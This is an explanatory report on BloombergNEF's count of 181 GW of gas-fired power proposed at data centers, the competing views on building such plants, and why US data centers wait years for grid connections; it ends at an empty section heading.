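# BloombergNEF's Count of 181 GW of Gas Power Planned at Data Centers

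## What BloombergNEF counted and how to read the number

On November 11, 2026, BloombergNEF, Bloomberg LP's energy research firm, published a count of the gas-fired power plants that developers have proposed to build alongside data centers. The plants would have a total capacity of 181 gigawatts, including 165 gigawatts in the United States.

The count comes from the research behind BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of how governments and utilities could connect data centers to the electricity grid sooner. The firm expects data centers' electricity use to roughly quadruple by 2035. Developers plan much of that growth in the US and Europe, where crowded grids are delaying new connections. Some developers are planning their own gas plants in response, because a data center can earn a great deal of money once it has power. Most of the study compares policies in 17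 markets for shortening the wait.

Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the company's founder, Michael Bloomberg, commissioned the study. It also funds climate work, including campaigns to close coal plants, so it has a position on fossil fuels. That position probably affects the count less than the framing, which presents on-site gas as a climate problem and faster grid connections as the remedy. BloombergNEF was already publishing totals of planned gas plants in March, and at least one other tally is higher. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, which found 189 gigawatts planned on site at US data centers as of the middle of the year.

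### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and grid connections

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. It measures how much power a plant can deliver, or a customer can draw, at one moment. According to Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*, a standard large nuclear plant produces about 1 GW, so the proposed gas plants would together have the capacity of about 180 such plants.

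BloombergNEF's 181 GW is the plants' combined capacity, the most power they could deliver at once if all of them were finished and running at full power. The electricity they would generate over a year is an amount of energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Real plants generate less because they stop for maintenance and reduce output when customers need less. The share of the maximum that a plant actually generates is its capacity factor. The plants' annual electricity output, fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions would all depend on their capacity factors.

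Peak demand is the most power a grid's customers draw at any one time. In Britain, the peak usually falls on a cold winter evening. Grid planners care more about the peak than the average because a grid has to supply electricity almost the instant people use it, so a system that can meet average demand can still fail when demand peaks.

Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, the shared network of power stations and power lines. To connect a large new site, the developer must apply, and planners then study what upgrades the grid would need, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes this process as taking years. Waiting applicants form the connection queue.

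Developers can avoid the queue by building a gas-fired plant at or beside the data center, mainly to supply it. People in the industry often call such plants "behind the meter" because they sit on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so the electricity reaches the computers without crossing the public grid. In the US, developers can also get permits for these plants and build them without the approval of utilities or the operators responsible for keeping the grid reliable, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026). Generating power this way usually costs more than taking it from the grid, but Musfika Mishi, an associate at BloombergNEF, told MIT Technology Review that speed is the biggest motive.

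### What is in the count

EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) describes the 181 GW as a global total that covers data centers of every kind, not only those for AI. BloombergNEF also charts proposals in countries outside the US and Europe. The proposals are at different stages and on different timelines, and BloombergNEF treats the total as an indicator of potential scale, not as a forecast of what developers will finish.

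BloombergNEF's total covers gas power planned at data centers, whether or not they will run AI. Demand for AI computing is plainly behind much of the list. Day and Chediak, who analyzed an earlier version of the data for Bloomberg News, found projects backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, by the big cloud-computing companies, and by newer operators that specialize in AI. But the list also includes projects from investor groups that are still looking for tenants, and nobody can say yet what the computers in those buildings would do. Calculating a total for AI alone would require guessing about each of those projects.

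The 181 GW is the total capacity of plants that have been publicly proposed. BloombergNEF drew on permits, news reports and company announcements for the total, which it published in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The total counts each gigawatt equally, whether the plant has turbines on order or has only been announced in a press release. Day and Chediak warn that the data include some phantom projects and long shots, and that developers are unlikely to build everything in them.

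It is less clear whether the November total includes plants that already run. In March, BloombergNEF counted these separately, with 2 GW operating and 114 GW planned. Including them would make little difference to the total. Newsroom America cites a larger estimate, from the research firm Cleanview, of 4.9 GW operating in the US, but even that is under 3% of 181 GW.

### Four times Britain's peak

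The total is usually compared with the peak demand of Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), an article for a newsletter about British infrastructure, uses a peak of 45 GW from the energy regulator Ofgem, which was the most the country drew in any half hour of the winter of 2025–26. The 181 GW total is 4.02 times that peak, or "about four times."

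Other sources put the peak higher. Campbell (2026), in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, cites a government figure of 51.5 GW for the winter of 2025, which would lower the ratio to 3.5. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* gives 50 GW, for a ratio of 3.6. The government's figure is higher partly because it covers the whole United Kingdom, including Northern Ireland, which has a separate grid but is too small to account for the entire gap. The rest probably comes from what each body counts as demand, for instance whether it includes power from small generators on local networks that the national operator does not meter. Sources that say "nearly four times" and "three and a half times" may therefore be using the same count of gas plants with different measures of the British peak.

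Whichever peak is used, the ratio is only a comparison of size and does not show whether Britain will have enough power or how much gas it will burn. The 181 GW is hypothetical supply, with start dates that differ from plant to plant, and nine-tenths of it is in the United States. The 45 GW is actual demand on the British grid during one half hour. According to Anthony at GridteamAI, BloombergNEF's press release does not name the United Kingdom. Subtracting the American plants leaves 16 GW for the rest of the world. If all of those plants were in Britain, which they are not, they would equal just over a third of the British peak.

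Most of the plants would be in the US, so US comparisons are more useful. The US plans total 165 GW, roughly sixteen times the 10 GW or so that Day and Chediak say New York City needs on a hot summer day. Existing data center capacity is a more relevant comparison. The US had a little over 47 GW installed at the end of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures that Utility Dive reported, and the planned on-site gas plants would have three and a half times that capacity.

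### From 114 to 181 gigawatts in eight months

BloombergNEF's total grew quickly during 2026, though the successive figures do not all have the same scope. The March count was global and totaled 114 GW across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the US. The "57-fold" in Bloomberg Law's headline compares that total with the 2 GW then operating, so it reflects the small base as much as the size of the plans.

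In July the firm was tracking 124 GW, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. This is probably a US total, because the article covers a report on American data centers. In August Day and Chediak used a count of 126 GW at 99 plants. All the projects they describe are in the US, across 22 states from Alaska to Georgia, with more than a third in Texas.

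| Month in 2026 | Planned capacity | Area | Number of sites | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 114 GW | World | 115 projects | Bloomberg Law |
| July | 124 GW | Probably US only | Not given | Latitude Media |
| August | 126 GW | US, 22 states | 99 plants | Day and Chediak |
| November | 181 GW | World | Not given | EconoTimes |
| November | 165 GW | US | Not given | EconoTimes |

The column of capacities mixes US and global totals, so not all of its figures can be compared directly. The US total rose from 126 GW in August to 165 GW in November, an increase of 31% in just under three months. The global total rose from 114 to 181 GW, or 59% in eight months. Comparing August's 126 GW with November's 181 GW gives a misleading increase of 44%, because the first figure is for the US and the second is global.

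Sites seem to be getting larger. The average project was about 1 GW in March, and the average plant was nearly 1.3 GW in August. Almost 90% of 115 projects is about 100, so the number of American sites on the list barely changed between the two dates. This inference is a little fragile, since a "project" in March and a "plant" in August may not be the same unit. But it fits what BloombergNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha said, as reported by Utility Dive, that there are more data centers, with more developers behind them, and that each one is bigger.

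The late jump is harder to explain. The American total rose by 2 GW between July and August, and by another 39 GW by November. Developers may have announced that much in a single season, or some of the plants that BloombergNEF added in the autumn may have been public for months, since Global Energy Monitor had already found 189 GW at American sites by midyear, when BloombergNEF had 124 GW. A change of definition could also account for part of the rise. The November figure is for plants "alongside" data centers, which could include a plant next door that also sells to the grid. Newsroom America's total for behind-the-meter plants alone is just over 115 GW for the US as of October, 50 GW below the figure that BloombergNEF published a few weeks later.

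Despite these caveats, planned gas capacity at data centers is still clearly growing. Global Energy Monitor's own total roughly doubled in the first half of the year. But a growth rate calculated from BloombergNEF's headlines alone could be well off. The four reports in the table are not independent confirmation of one another, because they all use BloombergNEF's data. Bloomberg Law and Bloomberg News also have the same owner as BloombergNEF.

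### The plans beside the forecasts of demand

BloombergNEF's press release *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that the world's data centers will use 2,354 TWh of electricity in 2035, or 7% of global demand. This is almost four times what they use now, which implies current use of about 600 TWh a year.

The 181 GW is capacity and the forecast is for energy, so comparing them requires a conversion. If the plants ran at full power all year, they would generate about 1,590 TWh (181 × 8.76), two-thirds of what BloombergNEF expects data centers to use. Day and Chediak use 60% as the industry's average rate of use. At that rate, the plants would generate about 950 TWh, which is 40% of the forecast and a little over half of the expected growth between now and 2035.

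These figures are upper limits because they assume that developers finish every plant by 2035. If developers built even half of the planned capacity, on-site gas would supply about a fifth of the electricity that data centers use worldwide, compared with a very small share today.

In the US, developers have announced more on-site gas capacity than all the data center growth BloombergNEF expects by 2035, although the firm also expects most data centers to have grid connections. Latitude Media reports a July BloombergNEF forecast that US data center capacity will grow by 147 GW, from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 194 GW by 2035. The US gas plants on the November list total 165 GW.

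The two figures can both be right. A plant that powers a data center without the grid needs spare turbines, so its capacity exceeds the load it serves. Some sites would use their own plant for a few years and then switch to the grid, so two power supplies may be planned for the same computers. The likelier reason for most of the gap is that the forecast is discounted for projects that may not be built, while the count of gas plants is not. BloombergNEF gets its 194 GW by applying historic build rates to the data centers developers have proposed. Mark Daly, a co-author of the forecast, told Latitude Media that even those rates could be "too generous," given how hard it has become to build a data center in the US.

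## Four views of the gas plans

Amazon and the governor of Texas consider it sensible for data centers to build their own gas plants when grid connections are slow. Environmental groups want governments to reject these plants or strictly limit them. BloombergNEF wants faster grid connections so that fewer developers have a reason to build the plants. Other analysts doubt that totals of announced projects predict well how much will be built.

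### Developers and supportive governments

The case for building runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and countries need more AI computing now, and waiting years for it would cost them a great deal.
2. The public grid cannot deliver the electricity in time.
3. A data center that builds and pays for its own plant does not push up other customers' bills.
4. Developers should therefore be free to build gas plants for their data centers, at least until the grid can serve them.

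Amazon has made this case for a site of more than 8,000 acres in Pecos County, Texas, where the gas plant could reach 7.65 GW. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, quotes company spokesperson Margaret Callahan, who said Amazon would pay the full cost of its power. The on-site plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families," she said, and is "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow." Callahan was answering worries about bills and permanence, and she took the need for the computing as given.

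Political leaders have argued that the power is needed. Keir Starmer, as British prime minister, called AI the "global race of our lives," and Vickers, writing for PoliticsHome, describes the congested grid as perhaps the biggest obstacle to Starmer's ambitions. In the US, Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) describes the Trump administration as "all-in" on the AI race. President Trump has also championed the continued use of fossil fuels, according to bdnews24's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), so on-site gas serves two of his aims. British officials sound more resigned. The Guardian's *More than 100 UK datacentres plan to burn gas to generate electricity* (2026) reports that they called gas at data centers an inevitable consequence of the long wait for grid connections, and conceded that it raises an "interesting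 question" about the country's climate targets.

Texas is the most important supporter, since it has more of the planned plants than any other state. Governor Greg Abbott has encouraged data centers to generate their own power, but in June 2026 he ordered the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to make data centers reuse their water, pay for the electrical infrastructure they need and avoid disrupting residential neighborhoods. He also wanted them to help lower households' electricity costs. Meta, OpenAI and two data center developers, QTS and Skybox, accepted the general standards. In August Abbott in effect paused data center approvals until regulators could audit the proposed projects. Webb reports that the pause could add months to the wait for grid power, which gives developers one more reason to generate their own.

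Makers of turbines and engines profit from the same argument but have little need to promote it. The three leading turbine manufacturers already report growing backlogs and lead times of several years, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos's (2026) analysis for Global Energy Monitor.

The claim about other customers' bills is probably the weakest premise. Amazon's promise is plausible to the extent that a data center with its own plant avoids the cost of new power lines. But the plant still burns gas and uses turbines that utilities also want to buy. Martos says the projects that go ahead are paying top prices for turbines and "pushing up electricity prices." If she is right, a data center could raise other customers' bills even if it draws no power from their grid.

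### Climate and community groups

Opponents start from the harm the plants would do:

1. A new gas plant emits carbon dioxide for as long as it runs, which could be decades.
2. It also pollutes the air that its neighbors breathe.
3. Nobody has shown that the extra computing is worth these harms.
4. Governments should therefore refuse on-site gas plants or limit them tightly.

Luke Metzger, executive director of the advocacy group Environment Texas, told Webb that the Texas grid has growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries. He fears that data centers required to bring their own power "will just build gas plants and increase climate and local air pollution."

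Metzger compares a gas plant with cleaner power from the grid, while Amazon compares it with having no power for years. Much of the argument is about which comparison is right for a given site, and that depends on what the developer would do if the state refused the gas plant. The developer might wait for the grid, build a smaller site, or go to another state and burn gas there. Refusal would cut emissions in the first two cases and do little to cut them in the third, though it would still spare the original site's neighbors the plant's local effects.

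In *TT#15*, the energy writer Chris Nelder (2026) questions whether the plants are needed and argues that the public should debate whether AI's "benefits justify locking in decades of additional emissions" before the technology companies get much further. Developers could reply that they are spending their own money. That is good evidence that customers want the computing, but weaker evidence that the plants are worth having overall, because the companies do not pay for most of the damage from their carbon dioxide. Nelder's argument does not show that the benefits are too small to justify the emissions, either. A full accounting would have to include whatever good the computing does, and nobody can measure that well in advance.

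The opponents also differ over how much to ban. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many European countries for November 6 and 7, at which local communities would call for an immediate moratorium on large data centers. The campaign argues that resources are already scarce and the world needs to use less energy, so its moratorium would stop a large data center even if it ran entirely on solar power.

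The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, takes a milder position. In its *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky, the institute's chief data and AI officer, calls for data centers to run on clean energy and disclose their energy and water use. He also wants companies to pay for their own grid upgrades and involve local communities from the start. A developer could meet these conditions and still build a very large data center, but probably not with a gas plant as its main power source.

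### Grid reformers

Some critics of the gas plans think that developers have no particular attachment to gas. David Pomerantz, who runs the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog that promotes renewables, told Day and Chediak that companies under pressure to get power fast are "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty." If so, a government could stop many of the plants without banning any of them, by making grid power available sooner. This is BloombergNEF's view:

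1. Developers plan their own gas plants mainly because the grid takes too long to connect them.
2. In the US and Europe, power from the grid causes lower emissions than power from an on-site gas plant.
3. Governments and utilities can shorten the wait.
4. They should therefore connect data centers faster, and replace fossil-fuel generation on the grid at the same time.

BloombergNEF calls a grid connection "the more sustainable option in developed markets." It worries less about emissions in the first few years than about those that follow. Many developers describe their plants as temporary, but a company that has paid for a plant may find it cheaper to keep running it than to switch it off. BloombergNEF calls this the risk of locking in fossil-fuel use, and it is the main reason the firm wants the grid connection to come before the plant.

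The argument depends on how clean the grid is. BloombergNEF warns that connecting data centers even faster can increase the burning of fossil fuels where coal supplies much of the electricity and connections are already fairly quick, as in some emerging markets. A milder version of this problem can arise in the US. When a new customer joins the grid, other power plants have to generate more or new ones have to be built, and in many American regions a developer can speed up its connection by investing in a new gas plant that feeds the grid. A reform that only shortened the queue might therefore lead developers to build some gas plants for the grid instead of at data centers.

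For this reason the second half of BloombergNEF's recommendation, cleaning up the grid, matters as much as the first, but it has fewer supporters. Faster connections have wide support. Axios reported in December 2025 that the US Energy Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, were working on a policy to speed them up, and Amazon says it wants to move its Pecos County site to the grid. But an administration that favors fossil fuels has no obvious reason to require a cleaner grid as well. BloombergNEF hopes that data centers will help, since customers this large could pay for new clean power plants where the rules encourage it. The firm also admits that most policies for faster connections are too new to judge.

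### Analysts who doubt the totals

A further group questions whether the plans are a sound basis for any policy:

1. A developer can announce a gas plant before it has turbines, financing or a tenant for the data center.
2. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which of the announced plants will go ahead.
3. The announced total is therefore a poor estimate of how much gas power data centers will have.
4. Governments should not base policy on it.

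Martos, who manages one of the databases in question, supplies the best evidence for the first three steps. More than half of the planned capacity in her count has no named turbine or engine maker, and she says it is "nearly impossible" to tell a "pie in the sky" proposal from one with a real chance. Day and Chediak also warn about phantom projects, and BloombergNEF itself does not treat its total as a forecast.

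None of these analysts states the fourth step outright. I inferred it from their doubts, and Martos might well resist it, since she also says that the plants that survive will be "locking in emissions." Anthony at GridteamAI has a different complaint, that 181 GW is "a fine number for a headline" but a poor one for British readers. He still thinks Britain has a problem, and spends the rest of his article on gas plants at British data centers, which he thinks the government's clean power target may fail to count.

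If many of the projects are speculative, both sides of the dispute over building them have a weaker case, because emissions would be lower than climate groups fear and unmet demand would be smaller than developers say. A regulator who planned for every project could also leave ordinary customers paying for power lines and pipelines that nobody uses. But even a tenth of the 165 GW planned in the US would be 16.5 GW, more than three times the capacity that Cleanview counts as operating at American data centers today.

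A government that accepts the doubts therefore needs a better count. Abbott's audit of proposed projects in Texas could produce one if regulators ask about equipment and financing and publish the answers.

### What the technology companies say about their climate goals

Several of the companies behind the gas plants made ambitious climate promises before the AI boom. Spokespeople for Amazon and Microsoft told Day and Chediak that the companies' climate goals have not changed. Both companies are backing very large gas plants about 30 miles apart in West Texas.

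Amazon aims to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, removing or offsetting whatever it still emits. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) puts the company's clean power agreements at more than 40 GW and judges that it appears to be keeping to its plan. Yet Amazon's emissions rose by more than 16% in 2025, to 80.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as amounts of carbon dioxide. Emissions from the electricity it bought rose by nearly 34%, even though the company says it matched all of its electricity use with renewable energy. That rise is probably partly because matching is calculated over a whole year. A company can buy enough solar power to equal its annual use while its data centers run at night on whatever the local grid supplies.

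The Pecos County plant would add to this. Webb reports that Texas regulators have allowed it to emit more than 33 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, about two-fifths of the total emissions Amazon reported for 2025. A permit sets a ceiling, so actual emissions could be much lower. Amazon says it is also exploring solar power and batteries for the site.

In November Amazon announced a further target, which bdnews24 describes as a 65% cut in the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit of electricity) from 2019 levels by 2030. Amazon could meet this target and still increase its total emissions from electricity if it used more than about 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019 (1 ÷ 0.35). The newsletter Memorandum objects that turbines burn the same gas whether or not the power travels over the public grid. Asked about this, an Amazon spokesperson said that the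 world "looks different now than when we co-founded the climate pledge," but that the commitment stands.

Microsoft set an earlier deadline, promising to be carbon-negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. In June 2026 it signed a 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67 GW gas plant that Chevron is building. The full term would run to 2046 or later, at least 15 years past Microsoft's deadline. To stay carbon-negative, Microsoft would have to pay every year for enough carbon removal to cover its share of the plant's emissions, or persuade Chevron to capture them.

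Google is more open about the difficulty. It still aims for its 2030 target but calls it a "moonshot." According to Memorandum, the company says on its data center website that its AI construction is "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing."

Critics are not reassured. Metzger says that many technology companies are already backtracking on their goals. Drew Wilkinson, a former Microsoft employee who organized colleagues to demand tougher climate measures, told Day and Chediak that few people had seen the change coming. A company can, though, keep a 2040 goal while its emissions rise in 2026. Outsiders will learn more from whether it pays for carbon removal and shuts its gas plants once it is connected to the grid than from the goal itself.

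### The Antalya pledge

Governments and companies could join a pledge on AI's energy use at COP31, the United Nations climate conference held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. The Turkish presidency published the text in October and formally launched the pledge on November 16 with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, manage AI systems responsibly from design to disposal, support reporting of their environmental effects, and help pay for climate uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. The pledge's examples of what signatories might do about power include running a larger share of their data centers on "zero- and low-emission energy." Governments can tick a box to show interest in gradually requiring such energy.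 The objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations."

The main text does not mention gas or on-site generation. It covers on-site gas plants, because they supply data centers, but does not forbid or limit them. It also does not define "low-emission." A company could raise the clean share of its power across all its sites and still build a gas plant at one of them. Other examples in the text come close to what grid reformers want, such as connecting data centers to the grid in a way that meets their demand sustainably, and allocating the cost of transmission upgrades appropriately. A government that already wanted to discourage on-site gas could cite these passages, but a government without that aim could also sign.

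ITU (2026) said at the launch that yearly tracking of progress until 2030 would ensure accountability. The World Resources Institute, which had read the pledge's text in October, approved of its direction but found no mechanism to hold signatories to their promises, no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centers, and no safeguards for air quality. Beyond Fossil Fuels warned that the pledge could give big technology companies a green stamp of approval without enough protection against dependence on fossil fuels, according to Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026).

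Few of those companies have signed the pledge so far. On the morning of the launch, Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, announced 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). bdnews24 gives a slightly later figure of 90 endorsements, only nine of them from countries (South Korea and eight small ones). The Chinese company Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond to questions. The US government did not attend the conference.

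The pledge therefore has almost no bearing on BloombergNEF's mostly American list. That could change, because the ITU is still talking to the large technology companies and will accept signatures until the next conference, at the end of 2027.

### The questions that divide the views

Some of the disagreement is about values. Two people could accept the same estimate of a plant's emissions and still disagree about whether the computing justifies those emissions. But most of the premises above are claims about how grids, plants and developers behave, which evidence can support or undermine.

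| Question | If yes, this helps | If no, this helps |
|---|---|---|
| Can governments and utilities shorten the wait for the grid within a few years? | Grid reformers | Developers |
| Will developers build most of the plants they have announced? | Climate groups, because total emissions would be large | Analysts who doubt the totals |
| Would power from the grid cause much lower emissions than on-site gas? | Climate groups and grid reformers | Developers |
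| Will the plants stop running once a grid connection arrives? | Developers | Climate groups and grid reformers |
| Do permits keep local air pollution at safe levels? | Developers | Community groups |
| Could solar power, batteries or nuclear power supply the same sites as quickly? | Climate groups, because refusing gas would cost less computing | Developers |
| Does a data center with its own plant leave other customers' bills unchanged? | Developers | Climate groups and grid reformers |

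## Why data centers wait for a grid connection in the United States

In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the developer of a large new site can expect to wait about four years for a grid connection. Building the data center takes only a year or two, according to Deloitte, so one that relied on the grid could sit finished but without power for two years or more. Developers say they are planning gas plants because of this gap. They are mostly right, although their own applications cause part of the delay, and the grid has more spare capacity than the wait suggests.

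### Two different queues

Grid operators keep one queue for customers who want to take power, such as data centers and factories, and another for projects that would supply it, such as power plants, solar farms and batteries. In Texas, New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* (2026) put the customer queue at 438 GW in late May and the supply queue at 452 GW.

News reports about data centers often quote how long power plants wait for a grid connection. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, cites a median of five years, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated for US power projects that came online in 2025. Quartz (2026) gives an average of more than eight years for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. That average almost certainly describes power plants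 too, because it is measured from the application to "commercial operation," when a plant starts selling electricity.

Neither number measures how long a data center waits for a grid connection. Delays in connecting power plants still affect data centers indirectly, because a region that takes eight years to connect a plant will have less electricity to offer new customers.

### A connection step by step

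Each utility has its own procedure. Blackwell (2026), who directs the data center practice at Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main utility, described Dominion's in a letter to PJM:

1. The developer applies. It must already control the site and have an engineered plan for it, and it pays a $250,000 deposit toward engineering costs.
2. Dominion studies the load. Over 9 to 12 months, its engineers work out which lines, substations and transformers the site needs, what they will cost and when power could arrive. The developer can still walk away.
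3. The two sides settle who pays. The developer has 90 days to request a construction contract and another 90 to sign it. By signing, it agrees to repay whatever Dominion has spent if it cancels, and Dominion reserves capacity for it.
4. Dominion orders the equipment and builds the connection. The developer first puts down deposits on the items that take longest to arrive. Dominion refunds them when it energizes the site, typically three years after the order.
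5. Dominion energizes the site. Before it will set a meter, the developer must sign a service agreement that fixes its contracted capacity, its collateral and its tariff.

These stages take 45 to 54 months in total, depending mostly on how quickly the developer signs. Equipment and construction take up most of that time, at 36 months. The total excludes any time a project spends in line before its study begins, and it would be longer for a site that needed a major new transmission line.

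Even short line extensions can take this long. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan* (2026) proposes extending two existing lines about 0.3 miles to connect a new substation for a data center in Stafford County, Virginia. The project's reference number dates from 2023, and Dominion has asked for the substation to enter service in July 2027. The site would draw only 26 MW in its first summer and about 214 MW by the summer of 2029. This case fits Blackwell's figures, but it is only a rough check on them because the customer may not have wanted power any earlier.

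In Texas, connection studies became an obstacle. ERCOT (2026) explains that it used to study large customers one at a time. Each new project affected the others and could force ERCOT to redo the studies of projects that were further along. State regulators did not approve formal rules for large customers until May 2025, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). In June 2026 they approved a different process, in which ERCOT studies many projects together.

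Developers in the first group, called Batch Zero, should learn in spring 2027 how much power the grid can reliably supply to each project. They will then have until about June to post financial security and prove that they control their sites. ERCOT plans to publish the final list of transmission upgrades in fall 2027, so developers whose projects depend on one of them probably cannot expect construction to start much before 2028. Some projects will move faster because ERCOT is preserving the capacity it allocated in earlier studies.

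Governor Abbott's audit has added another delay. In an August presentation to regulators, ERCOT (2026) reported that 17 data centers and cryptocurrency sites had completed every step except getting ERCOT's approval to energize. Their combined peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years. Nothing in the presentation suggests that the sites lack equipment or power lines. ERCOT has paused those approvals until it finishes checking the projects in Batch Zero, and plans to file its findings on December 10, 2026.

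### How much power developers have requested

On October 30, 2026, Dominion said it had 54.9 GW of data center capacity at various stages of contracting (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*), up from 47 GW in July 2025. Its data center customers drew 4 GW at their combined peak that year. Much of the 54.9 GW may never be built, since only a little over 12 GW is under service agreements, the last of the three contracts. In July 2025, almost two-thirds of the 47 GW was still at the study stage, when a developer has risked little more than its deposit.

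The Texas queue is far larger and has grown much faster. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, Latitude Media reported. By August 2026 it had reached about 474 GW, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which cites Abbott's letter ordering the audit. The record for demand on ERCOT's grid in Texas is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

BloombergNEF reports that Ohio's largest published pipeline, Ohio Power Company's, shrank from more than 30 GW of requests to 13 GW after the company introduced a special tariff for large customers.

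PJM covers both Dominion's territory and Ohio Power's, but developers there apply to the local utility, so PJM has no single queue like the one in Texas. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM and its transmission owners to defend PJM's rules, according to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC thinks the rules may be inadequate, partly because they may not explain in enough detail how large customers apply and how planners study them. The best available measure for the whole region is PJM's 2025 forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for about 30 GW.

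| Market | Date | Capacity | What the figure measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia (Dominion) | October 2026 | 54.9 GW | Data centers at any stage of contracting | DiGangi |
| Texas (ERCOT) | August 2026 | 474 GW | All pending requests from large customers | Pillsbury |
| Ohio (Ohio Power) | November 2026 | 13 GW | Requests left after the new tariff | BloombergNEF |
| PJM, including Dominion and Ohio Power | 2025 | About 30 GW | Forecast growth in data center demand, 2024–2030 | Quartz |

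The first three rows count what customers have asked for, and the last is a forecast of what they will use, so adding them together would be meaningless.

### Equipment

A limited number of factories make high-voltage transformers and switchgear, and utilities across the country are ordering them at the same time. The clearest sign of the problem is that Dominion takes three years from order to energizing, although that period also includes construction. In a survey reported in a sponsored article on Utility Dive, data center companies said utilities' connection timelines were running one and a half to two years longer than expected. The survey is weaker evidence than Dominion's contracts because the sponsor has an interest in the subject.

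Equipment shortages also slow power plant construction. In its report on its first failure to secure enough generating capacity, PJM attributes the shortfall to the surge in data center demand combined with "the realities of global supply chain friction." Gas turbines are among the equipment in short supply, and developers that build their own plants need them too.

### Transmission lines

The US power industry had little reason to expand the grid for about 25 years. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities had spare capacity left from the expansions of the 1980s and 1990s, and then "got out of practice" at building. He estimates that data centers now account for about half of the growth in demand. Electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories make up the rest, so utilities would need new lines even without more data centers.

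Texas is an example of the backlog. In February 2026 it had $32.6 billion of transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction, according to ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026). Utilities expected to put about $7.5 billion of projects into service during the rest of the year. At that pace, the existing projects would take more than four years to finish. By the end of May, ERCOT was reviewing proposals worth another $29 billion.

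Finding a route for a transmission line can be as hard as paying for it. Texas regulators have approved new 765-kilovolt lines, partly for data centers and partly to electrify the oil and gas industry. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher and lifelong Republican voter, told a state House committee that he did not want one crossing his family's land and that he was about to vote for a Democrat. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the lines and the data centers had become issues in the November elections. Deloitte says that some of the lines needed to carry renewable power to customers can take more than a decade to build.

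### Generation at peak hours

Even with all the wires it needs, a data center may have to wait if its region has too few power plants to serve it on the hottest or coldest days. Gramlich says utilities generally do not connect new customers they cannot reliably serve.

The shortage is easiest to see in PJM, which holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for its forecast peak, plus a reserve in case plants break down or demand is higher than expected. The auction for the year from mid-2027 was the first to fall short, leaving PJM with a reserve of 14.4% instead of the 20% it wanted. The next auction, in July 2026, fell short by more. PJM (2026) reported that it had secured 6,831 MW less than its reliability requirement for 2028–29.

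High prices have not yet brought in many new plants. The July auction cleared at the maximum price FERC allows but attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, including 208 MW from upgrades to existing plants, according to Utility Dive. PJM expects data center demand to grow by nearly 60 times that 525 MW by 2030. New plants could still enter later auctions, but the long wait in the generators' queue makes it hard to add them quickly in response to a high price.

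PJM aims for a reserve large enough that it would expect to cut customers off about once in ten years. A shortfall of this kind raises the risk of outages during a few extreme hours but does not mean that PJM lacks power on an ordinary day.

### Speculative and duplicate applications

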